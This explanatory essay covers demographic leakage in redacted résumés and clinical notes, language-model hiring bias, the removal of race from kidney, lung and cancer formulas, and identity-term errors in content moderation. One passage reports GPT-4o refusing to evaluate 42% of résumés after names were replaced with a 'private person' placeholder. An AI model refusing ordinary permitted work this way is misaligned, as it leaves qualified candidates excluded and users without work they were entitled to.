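Anonymity is harder to maintain in a small class, where a teacher may recognise a student's handwriting or favourite argument. The Stockholm results suggest that anonymity also matters most in these classes. It would help to have students type their answers and a teacher from another class mark them, but typed text can still reveal something about its writer, and language models are good at detecting such clues.

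Other kinds of assessment lose more when they are anonymised. A supervisor who has discussed a thesis for months will recognise it without a name, and may need to judge how independently the student worked. A second marker can read the thesis anonymously but cannot judge the student's independence. Coursework has the same problem if the mark depends on how a student responded to earlier comments. A transcript of an oral exam would hide the student's face and voice, but in a language exam it would also remove the pronunciation the examiner is supposed to assess.

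When a student has support needs, anonymous marking has to let some information through, but a human marker or grading model needs only the adjustment, not the student's name or diagnosis. Orchestras already divide information this way in auditions, where the jury sees a number and only the personnel manager knows which musician it belongs to.

A school or university should keep such a list too, because without it nobody could check whether anonymous marks still differ between groups. Before adopting anonymity, the institution could also have examiners mark a sample of scripts both with and without names, as in the Danish experiment. If one group gets higher marks when names are shown, its students would lose from the change, and the institution can decide whether the extra marks were favouritism or earned.

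## What redacted résumés and redacted clinical notes still reveal

Proxies can reveal identity in a redacted text, as handwriting can in an anonymous exam. Demographic leakage is the extent to which a reader can still infer a hidden attribute after redaction. Researchers have measured it in résumés and clinical notes with nearly the same test and found a lot in both. There is much less evidence that models use what they could infer.

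### How to test for leakage

1. Delete names and other direct identifiers from a set of documents.
2. Have a model guess the hidden attribute, such as sex or race, from each redacted document.
3. Score the guesses against the truth.
4. In a separate run, carry out a counterfactual audit in which only the remaining clues vary.

For step 2, an auditor can train a small classifier on documents with known answers or ask a language model to guess. The classifier gives a rough idea of how much information the text contains, while the language model's guess indicates what that model recognises without special training, which may be less.

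The usual score for an attribute with two values is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model correctly ranks two documents drawn at random, one from each group. Suppose a model rates how likely each of four résumés is to be a woman's. It gives the two women's résumés 0.9 and 0.4, and the two men's 0.6 and 0.2. The woman's résumé has the higher rating in three of the four possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

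Accuracy can look high when one group is much larger, as with the native speakers in the essay study, but always guessing the larger group gives an AUC of only 0.5. For attributes with several values, researchers often use the F1 score, which also has a maximum of 1. It combines the share of guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members that the model correctly identifies.

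### Clues that survive in résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, ran an early version of the test on 709,000 real résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills so that a classifier could not rely on occupation to guess sex. A classifier that counted words predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85. Deleting names, email addresses and links reduced the AUC to 0.78, and deleting gendered words such as "waitress" reduced it to 0.75. Deleting hobbies made no further difference.

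BigBird, a more capable language model of the time, scored 0.82 on the same redacted text. Its clues included "scout" for men and "ballet" for women. Redaction that seems adequate when tested with one model may therefore fail against a better one.

The newer studies add clues to invented résumés to show what each clue contributes. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, researchers in Singapore wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 real job postings. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background, for a total of 4,100 résumés including the originals. None contained a name, but the models tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and sex with at least 0.911.

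The researchers also removed the clues step by step and had Gemini 3 Flash guess again.

| Clues in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but sex became clear only as several weaker clues added up. The clues were deliberately stereotypical, such as volunteering at a mosque, and 32 human volunteers recognised them about as well as the models did.

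The clues also affected decisions. When 18 models compared each version with its neutral original, the win rates of the best- and worst-placed of the eight groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the groups differed by 6.3 points in how often they reached the top score for a job. Chinese men ranked highest on both measures, and Malay and Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. Chance would produce some gap, but the models' rankings of the groups were more alike than chance would explain.

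It is less clear that the models were responding to ethnicity. In a follow-up test, the résumés differed only in the languages they listed, and all four models chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often. None of the job postings required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese, so a model could favour Mandarin speakers because the language is useful for dealing with customers. That would still disadvantage Malay and Indian applicants, but it is a different fault from ranking them lower because of their ethnicity.

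### Résumés with the same language

In *Beyond the Name*, Qiangju Chen and Yang Xiao tested what résumés would still reveal about a candidate's background if an employer deleted the languages line. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version listed English as the only language. The versions differed in a short section on community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none.

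Nine open models identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases, even though they could answer that they could not tell. Every model was always right when given the most explicit clues, but with the faintest clues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. An audit that uses only obvious clues will miss these differences.

This ability had almost no detectable effect on the scores. When the models rated candidates from 0 to 100, the results ruled out a common difference of more than 0.13 points between minority and Anglo versions. A yes-or-no question about shortlisting was less informative because most models shortlisted everyone. All candidates met every essential requirement, so borderline candidates would have made a harder test.

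The Singapore and Australian results conflict less than they seem. The Singapore résumés varied in language, which employers may value in itself. The top-score measure is also very sensitive to small differences. If 40 candidates score 88 and one scores 87, the average barely changes, but only that one candidate misses the top score. Small differences would also decide who gets an interview when an employer has many similar applicants and few interviews, so a tiny average difference does not guarantee equal shortlists.

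### How forced choices produced a ratio of 0.39

Chen and Xiao also asked the models to choose between pairs of résumés. When a tie was an option, seven of the nine models chose it for at least 94% of pairs. When the models had to pick one résumé, comparisons with Anglo résumés produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. Read as an impact ratio, this would suggest severe discrimination.

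The researchers attribute it to how they asked the question. Besides the position effect already described, the models preferred fuller résumés. They chose a résumé with an ethnically neutral extra section over a version without that section 64.8% of the time. They chose résumés whose extra section contained ethnic clues, including Anglo ones, between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time.

When a model must choose between two candidates, dividing one group's selection rate by the other's magnifies any imbalance, because each win for one group is a loss for the other. If the groups win 45% and 55% of the pairs, the ratio is 0.82. At 40% and 60% it is 0.67, and at 28% and 72% it is 0.39. Yet if the model declares a tie in 95% of pairs when ties are allowed, it has a preference in only the other 5%, and those preferences could create a gap of at most five percentage points. An auditor who forbids ties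 should therefore also report how often the model declares them when allowed.

### Résumés written by language models

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, which can add clues the applicants never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 German and Turkish names, half men's and half women's, and had five models write the résumés. The profiles did not state sex or ethnicity, so any systematic difference in wording came from the name in the prompt.

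The researchers then removed the names and personal details and merged masculine and feminine job titles. A simple classifier could still identify the sex suggested by the original name, with an AUC of 0.900 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. On résumés by the same three models, it did little or no better than chance at telling whether the original name was Turkish or German.

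For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier needed only about five words on average. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered equivalents *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into one term. Merging *Fachkraft* with them would remove this clue without losing any information, though other clues might remain. Applicants could more simply leave their names out of the prompt. Leininger and colleagues did not test hiring decisions and warn that leakage does not prove discrimination.

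A larger study, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned a gender in each prompt, and six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. After direct references to gender were removed, a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy. Giving the models more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in their résumés.

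This study also tested screening. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. According to an expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the difference in scores was about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. Where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. An audit that pooled all occupations would have missed this, just as pooled figures hid adverse impact at pymetrics. The bias accumulated during both writing and screening, so leaked wording may not explain all of it.

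### Race in nursing notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, applied the leakage test to 4.2 million nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at a hospital in Boston and another in New York. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that pointed to race. Their best classifiers still identified the patient's race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

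| Kind of clue | Words that pointed to a Black patient | Words that pointed to a White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | Mongolian (a type of birthmark) | reddened, pale, bruising, rash |
| Family and religion | (family) members, Baptist, Bible | husband, spouse, kosher |

Some of these differences are expected because sickle cell disease and asthma are more common in Black patients. The differences in words about skin are more worrying because nurses should record bruises and pallor in every patient who has them. Nurses may be overlooking these signs on darker skin, although the notes alone cannot prove it.

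The family words partly reflect a higher marriage rate among the White women. But even among married women, the Boston notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Judgements of character differed too. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In one example, adding "Loving and caring" to a note about a visiting mother changed a model's prediction of race from Black to White.

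Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted Boston notes to 42 physicians. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. This is weaker evidence that machines outperform doctors than it seems, because the best classifiers used all of a patient's notes together, while the physicians saw one note per patient. The researchers had also picked four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified and two for which its predictions were uncertain, so the model would have scored about 50% on these ten. The result does show that doctors cannot reliably recognise race in a single redacted note, so a hospital should not count on them to notice when a model responds to race.

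These AUCs come from classifiers that predate current language models. A stronger model would probably extract at least as much information from the same notes, as BigBird did from résumés.

### Recovering identity and using it

A model's ability to recover a hidden attribute doesn't imply that it uses the attribute in its decisions, or vice versa, but reports of leakage often merge the two claims. The models in the Australian study usually recognised a candidate's background but still scored everyone almost the same. Conversely, OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from African American Vernacular English, but it suggested lower salaries when a question was in that dialect.

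The nursing study shows one way recovered information can affect decisions. Adam and colleagues took real redacted notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, randomly assigned half the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment, and invented biased treatment decisions. At the lowest level of bias, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment. The researchers then trained a model on these decisions, giving it the notes and whether each patient had the condition, but not the patient's race.

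The model reproduced about a third of the bias. A 10-percentage-point gap in the training data led to a 3-point gap in its recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points. The model learned to use clues about race in the notes because predicting the biased decisions well required some information about race.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Parasurama and Sedoc recount that Amazon built a screening tool that received no explicit information about gender but learned from past hiring decisions to rate men's résumés higher, by picking up on words that men used more often, such as "executed". A general language model not trained on an employer's decisions would not learn that employer's bias in this way, though it may have other biases from its original training.

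Even in a counterfactual audit, a model may change its decision because of the clue itself, as with Mandarin in Singapore, rather than the group the clue suggests. An auditor can check this by testing several unrelated clues for the same group. If a language, a club and a volunteering role each shift the decision in the same direction, the model is probably responding to the group. If only the language does, the model is more likely to be responding to the language itself.

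If redacted text still reveals race or sex, an employer or hospital can no longer argue that removing those details prevents its system from discriminating. It has to test the system's decisions, even if nobody has shown that the model uses the leaked information.

### The cost of deleting more clues

Deleting more clues from a résumé often removes little useful information. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and references to being a husband, wife, mother or father. A recruiter needs almost none of this. Colleges are the main exception, because the name of a women's college reveals a graduate's sex but also gives information about her education.

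Parasurama and Sedoc tested how much hiding applicants' sex weakens résumé screening. They deleted the words that best predicted sex, from the top 100 to the top 40,000, and measured how well a screening model could still predict which applicants got a callback. Its performance began to decline only after the AUC for predicting sex had fallen to about 0.7. They may have hidden less than that AUC suggests, because they did not retrain the sex classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have learned to use the remaining words. Predicting callbacks is also an imperfect test of screening quality, since callbacks can reflect recruiters' own biases.

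In a clinical note, many of the clues are medical findings. Consider this invented note:

> Sickle cell disease. Pale, short of breath, new bruising on left arm. Husband visiting.

Replacing "husband" with "relative" in a clinical note does no harm in most cases, but deleting clues to race can remove medical information. Sickle cell disease can cause a life-threatening lung complication, so deleting the diagnosis could leave a patient's shortness of breath unexplained. Bruising can be a sign of a bleeding disorder or an injury. Even the word "difficult" can matter, because nurses use "difficult stick" for a patient whose veins are hard to find.

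The hospital would lose this information without making the notes anonymous. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Deleting words also cannot correct records that were unequal from the start. If nurses overlooked bruises on Black patients, removing the word "bruising" from White patients' notes would make the records more similar but worsen care for both groups.

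### Redaction for privacy and for fairness

Hospitals already remove identifying details from notes before sharing them for research, but they do it to protect privacy. They must remove names, addresses and record numbers, which could link a note to a particular person. They can keep race and sex, because these apply to millions of people and researchers often need them.

The Boston notes came from MIMIC, a public database of de-identified hospital records. They still contained words such as "Black" and "Caucasian", which Adam and colleagues had to delete. A hospital that gives a model de-identified notes may therefore still be giving it information about patients' race.

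Redaction for privacy and redaction for fairness can also fail separately. "A 54-year-old Black woman with chest pain" protects the patient's privacy but reveals her race, sex and age. "The patient, who is the mayor of this town, has chest pain" mentions none of these but identifies the patient to anyone who lives there. An AUC of 0.83 for predicting race means that redaction for fairness has failed, but it does not mean that anyone could identify the patients.

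### Telling a model to ignore identity

Telling a model to ignore identity seems to avoid the drawback of deletion, since the document stays intact. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 men's and 12 women's names.

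With the names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was still 0.14 points, and the change was not statistically significant. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about two fifths. The researchers tested only one instruction, and another wording might work better.

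Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap in the four models with usable results. As in Rozado's CV experiment, this was bound to happen because the man's and woman's versions differed only in name. The result is therefore weak evidence about real résumés.

In Rozado's experiments with choices between two people, deleting the explicit gender field reduced the preference for women in beneficial decisions but did not end it, probably because the names remained.

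*Automating inequality?* also found that asking for neutrality left much of the bias in place. An instruction to favour women overcorrected, by more than 20% of the score, according to the expert quoted by SMC España. Instructions can change a model's decisions, but it is hard to remove one bias this way without creating another.

Redaction can have side effects. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder that labelled the candidate as a private person, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés. They attribute the refusals to a conflict with the model's safety filter. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, a measure meant to protect candidates would exclude qualified ones. A more ordinary placeholder, such as "Candidate A", might avoid the problem, but an employer would need to test it first.

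A hospital cannot delete diagnoses, so it depends on instructions more than an employer does. But the models in the Japanese study failed to ignore even a name, which is easy to identify and irrelevant to the job. An instruction to ignore race is harder still to apply to a word like "bruising", which is necessary for the diagnosis.

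## Removing race from clinical formulas

Some formulas that turn test results into a diagnosis or a place on a waiting list have included race for decades. Removing race is a cleaner test of blinding than deleting words from a nurse's note, because anyone can calculate how each patient's result changes. American transplant programmes no longer use race to estimate kidney function, and lung specialists now recommend leaving it out too. With both changes, more Black patients count as ill enough for care. In a study of cancer recurrence, however, a model without race missed a larger share of recurrences among minority patients than one that included it.

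### How the kidney formula delayed transplants

The glomerular filtration rate measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate (eGFR) is around 100 in a healthy young adult and below 15 in kidney failure.

In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published an equation that became standard. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

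eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

The developers included the multiplier because Black participants in their data filtered blood faster, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. An older equation used a larger multiplier, 1.210, according to HCPLive (2026).

A 45-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8 has an eGFR of 18.0 if he is White. If he is Black, that figure is multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to 20.9. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis begins to build up waiting time for a transplant when his eGFR falls to 20, so only the White man's time can start at once. The Black man qualifies when his unmultiplied eGFR falls to 17.3 (20/1.159). If the unmultiplied figure falls by two points a year, he starts building up waiting time about 16 months later than a White man with the same test results.

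The 2021 CKD-EPI equation has no term for race. Its developers did not simply delete the multiplier, which would have given everyone the lower figure. They refitted the equation to data from all participants together:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Both men now get 19.1, so both qualify. Because the new figure lies between the two old ones, a White patient who was just under 20 on the old equation can now be just above 20.

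### Giving back lost waiting time

In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function for new listings. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, the ban did not help Black patients already on the list. A second OPTN policy, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, took effect on 5 January 2023. It gave transplant programmes a year to find Black candidates with an eGFR test result that was above 20 with the race multiplier but would have been 20 or below without it. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, these candidates' waiting time counts from the date of that test.

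Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effects among 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a correction to their waiting time, HealthDay reports. The median correction credited them with an extra 1.7 years on the list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while the average wait for a kidney is three to five years. The transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. OPTN (2024) found that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years.

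Other changes in the transplant system may have contributed to these gains. Deaths on the waiting list also fell among Black candidates, but they fell in every other group too, so the correction may not be the cause.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible to regain waiting time for a kidney transplant. Only 109 did, gaining between one month and 21 years. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results that the policy required, and nine had died.

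The multiplier also explains only part of the racial gap in transplants. The meta-analysis *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure* found that Black patients had 60% lower odds than White patients of receiving a kidney from a living donor. These kidneys usually come from a relative or friend and go straight to the recipient, so extra waiting time makes little difference.

Hospitals had to know which patients were Black to correct the old delays. If they had deleted race from patients' records as well as from the formula, they would have treated new candidates equally but left those delays in place.

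### Lung function and what counts as normal

To test a patient's lungs, doctors measure how much air the patient can blow out and compare it with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 an international group, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), published separate equations for four racial or ethnic groups. According to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, Black people's lung function is 12% to 15% lower on average than that of White people of the same age, sex and height, so the 2012 equations predicted lower values for Black patients. The American Thoracic Society now recommends a newer equation, GLI Global, which is the same for all racial and ethnic groups.

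The invented example below shows how the change can affect two patients. In it, a doctor treats anything under 80% of the expected volume as low, although real laboratories use a statistical cut-off.

| Patient | Measured volume | Expected with race | Share of expected | Expected without race | Share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.9 litres | 3.4 litres | 85% | 3.7 litres | 78% |
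| White | 3.1 litres | 4.0 litres | 78% | 3.7 litres | 84% |

The Black patient becomes abnormal and the White patient becomes normal, although neither patient's lungs have changed.

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compared the old and new equations on real test results. The new equations raised the number of Black people classified as having restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air, by nearly 40%. More than 20% of the Black people tested moved to a more severe category. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, at a hospital that serves many poor patients, normal results became less common for Black patients and more common for White and Hispanic patients.

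Counting new diagnoses does not show who benefits, because a diagnosis can lead to earlier treatment but can also make a patient ineligible for an operation or a job. If an agency bases disability payments on the same test, the Black patient in the example might gain compensation but lose work that requires healthy lungs, while the White patient might lose compensation.

Some evidence suggests that the new classifications are more accurate. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one medical centre over time. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal had a similar lung function trajectory to Black patients whose results were abnormal on both equations. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those whose results were normal on both. The finding needs repeating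 elsewhere, but it is better evidence than a change in the number of diagnoses, because the researchers checked the classifications against patients' later lung function.

### Cancer recurrence with and without race

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors try to identify the patients whose cancer is likely to return so they can monitor them more closely. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested what race adds to this prediction, using the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. One model left out race and ethnicity. Another included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. Both predicted each patient's risk of recurrence within three years, and the researchers compared error rates using a 5% risk as the threshold for closer monitoring.

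| Patients | Cancer returned within three years | False negatives, without race | False negatives, with race | False positives, without race | False positives, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

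The model without race estimates the same risk of recurrence for Black and White patients whose other details match, although cancer returned more often in Black patients. Including race raises the estimates for many minority patients, so the model detects more of their recurrences, but more of these patients also get unnecessary tests.

The overall false-negative rate barely changes (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it), so including race mostly changes which patients the model misses. Multiplying each group's rate by its size suggests that the model with race would catch about one more recurrence among Black patients, three more among Hispanic patients and five more among Asian patients, but would miss about ten more among White patients. With so few cases, the differences for Black and Hispanic patients could be due to chance.

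Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may make predictions less accurate for minority patients. Their results for Black patients are mixed. The model without race underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimated it for low-risk ones. Including race largely corrected these errors but lowered the AUC for Black patients from 0.79 to 0.76, so the model was slightly worse at ranking them by risk.

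The researchers also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary monitoring. At a 5% threshold, catching one recurrence counts as much as avoiding 19 false positives. Net benefit for Black patients was 72.5% without race in the model and 70.9% with it, while for Asian patients it was 65.7% without race and 67.5% with it. For Hispanic patients, it was slightly higher with race (66.2%) than without it (65.2%), but monitoring every Hispanic patient would have given a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than using either model.

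### The argument over race as an input

Those who want race removed argue that it is a poor stand-in for what affects health. It groups together people with very different ancestry, such as recent immigrants from Africa and Black Americans whose families have lived in the United States for generations. It can also stand in for pollution, poverty or poor medical care, which vary within a group and can change. If these harms caused part of the average difference in lung function, a lower standard for Black patients treated the damage as normal.

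On this view, removing race should bring results closer to patients' real health. The follow-up of lung patients supports this. The rise in kidney transplants shows that Black patients gained access to care, an important benefit, but not that the new estimates are more accurate.

Those who want to keep race for now mostly agree that it is a social category. They argue that it still helps predict risk, and that removing it before doctors have something better can harm the patients the change was meant to help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* adds that race can compensate for poor data. If doctors record family history less completely for Black patients, a record with no family history of cancer is less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one, and a formula that ignores race cannot account for that difference.

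If this position is right, removing race will make estimates less accurate for groups that differ from the majority. The poorer fit for Black patients in the cancer study supports it. Khor and colleagues also cite kidney studies that support it, in which equations without race underestimated filtration more for Black people than for White people. An estimate that is too low helps a patient join the transplant list sooner, but it can also rule out a useful drug such as metformin, a common diabetes medicine that doctors avoid when the eGFR is below 30.

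Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence arises because race changed the results of different formulas in different directions. Including race in the kidney and lung formulas made Black patients look healthier, so removing it made them eligible for more care. In the cancer model, including race made many minority patients look sicker, so removing it meant less monitoring. A hospital therefore has to examine each formula, and each decision that depends on it, separately.

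A better measurement can sometimes remove the need for race in a formula. For example, laboratories can also estimate kidney function from cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. There is no equally simple substitute for whatever race represents in the cancer data.

### The duty to identify and mitigate

US law does not tell hospitals to delete race from their formulas. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation issued under it in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", which include any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions. A kidney equation qualifies, and so does a language model that advises on triage. Under the text in eCFR's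 *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the federal government's online edition of the rules, a hospital:

- must not discriminate through its use of these tools;
- must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected attribute;
- must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

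The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties on 1 May 2025.

*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) under the previous administration, explained how a hospital could comply. The hospital could switch to a kidney equation without race, or keep the old one and make sure that Black patients did not lose referrals or places on the transplant list because of it. The letter treats race as more suspect than age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose.

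Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, can give falsely high readings in patients with darker skin. They have no race setting to remove. HHS suggested training staff to check these patients for other signs of breathing trouble, which requires them to take skin colour into account.

However, the duty to identify tools covers only those with inputs that measure a protected attribute. It would cover the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used age and sex, though not race. A similar tool that predicted costs from past bills alone would fall only under the general ban, even if it disadvantaged Black patients in the same way. The letter suggests a counterfactual audit, which tests whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race. That test would flag the cancer model that includes race but not the one that missed a larger share of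 minority patients' recurrences, so a hospital would also have to compare error rates.

The regulation remains in force, but its effect is uncertain. In 2025 the American College of Radiology warned that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and that the department's enforcement plans were unclear. That October, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The HHS notice of the decision does not list Section 92.210, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, age and disability.

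In July 2026 HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the source of Section 1557's ban on race discrimination. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The wording of 92.210 is unchanged, but it is unclear whether HHS would now act against a formula that disadvantages Black patients unintentionally. HHS also deleted a provision that let federally funded programmes give special consideration to race to reach groups they served inadequately. Hospitals may therefore find it harder to defend a future remedy like the waiting-time correction, which only Black candidates could receive.

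## Identity terms and reclaimed slurs in content moderation

Automated systems now do much of content moderation, which means deciding whether posts break a platform's rules. A résumé or a kidney formula involves one person's identity, but a social media post can involve three: those of the person who wrote it, the target it attacks, and a group it merely mentions. Researchers have found errors connected with each of these identities, and an audit of one is a poor guide to the others.

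### Speaker, target and mentioned group

Some mild invented posts show how the swaps differ.

| Identity that changes | Post | Swap | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned group | "My Jewish neighbour lent me a ladder." | "Jewish" becomes "Methodist" | No, because both posts are harmless |
| Target | "Don't rent to Catholics. You can't trust them." | "Catholics" becomes "drummers" | Often, because hate speech rules usually protect religions but not hobbies |
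| Speaker | "Typical queers, late again." | The author is a hostile stranger instead of a gay friend | Possibly, because friendly teasing becomes an insult |

In a hiring audit, swapping names should never change the decision. A moderation auditor, like a medical one, has to decide in advance whether each swap should change the outcome. For example, changing "Catholics" to "Muslims" in the second post should make no difference, but changing it to "drummers" might.

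*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "asymmetric counterfactual" for cases where swapping one identity term for another should change a classifier's answer. Its example is "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they don't. A system that had to score both the same would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on comments that human raters had judged harmless. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, whereas an attack may depend on its target.

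### Text that mentions a group

Early moderation systems often treated the name of a group as a sign of abuse. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that a toxicity model wrongly flagged many comments containing words such as "gay". Garg and colleagues attributed these errors to the training data, in which such words appeared unusually often in toxic comments. Their own baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely.

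Dialect caused a similar problem. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) cites 2019 work by Sap and colleagues showing that hate speech detectors may disproportionately penalise speakers of African American English. Those detectors are old, but the newer models Törnberg tested also rated messages as more toxic when he rewrote them in African American Vernacular English.

Commercial services still make errors of the first kind. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five services on about 568,000 texts from seven datasets, including comments, tweets and summaries of films and television episodes. The services were Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's tool for scoring the toxicity of online comments, and four based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers labelled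 texts as relating to any of nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people. The labels describe what a text is about, and its author may belong to a different group.

Their measure, speech suppression, compares false-positive rates among texts that a service should allow:

speech suppression = false-positive rate for texts about the group / false-positive rate for all texts

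A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags acceptable texts about a group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. For services that return a score instead of a decision, the researchers divided the median scores in the same way.

Every service suppressed speech about at least one group, and most did so at two or three times the overall rate. Perspective API came closest to equal treatment; its worst ratio was 1.58, for LGBT content. Majority groups, including men and white people, were also affected. The most consistent problem was with text about non-Christian religions. Proebsting and colleagues found that all five services disadvantaged such text, even after controlling for its other features.

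The reasons for the wrong flags followed stereotypes. Services were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. An auditor using only a single toxicity score would have missed this pattern.

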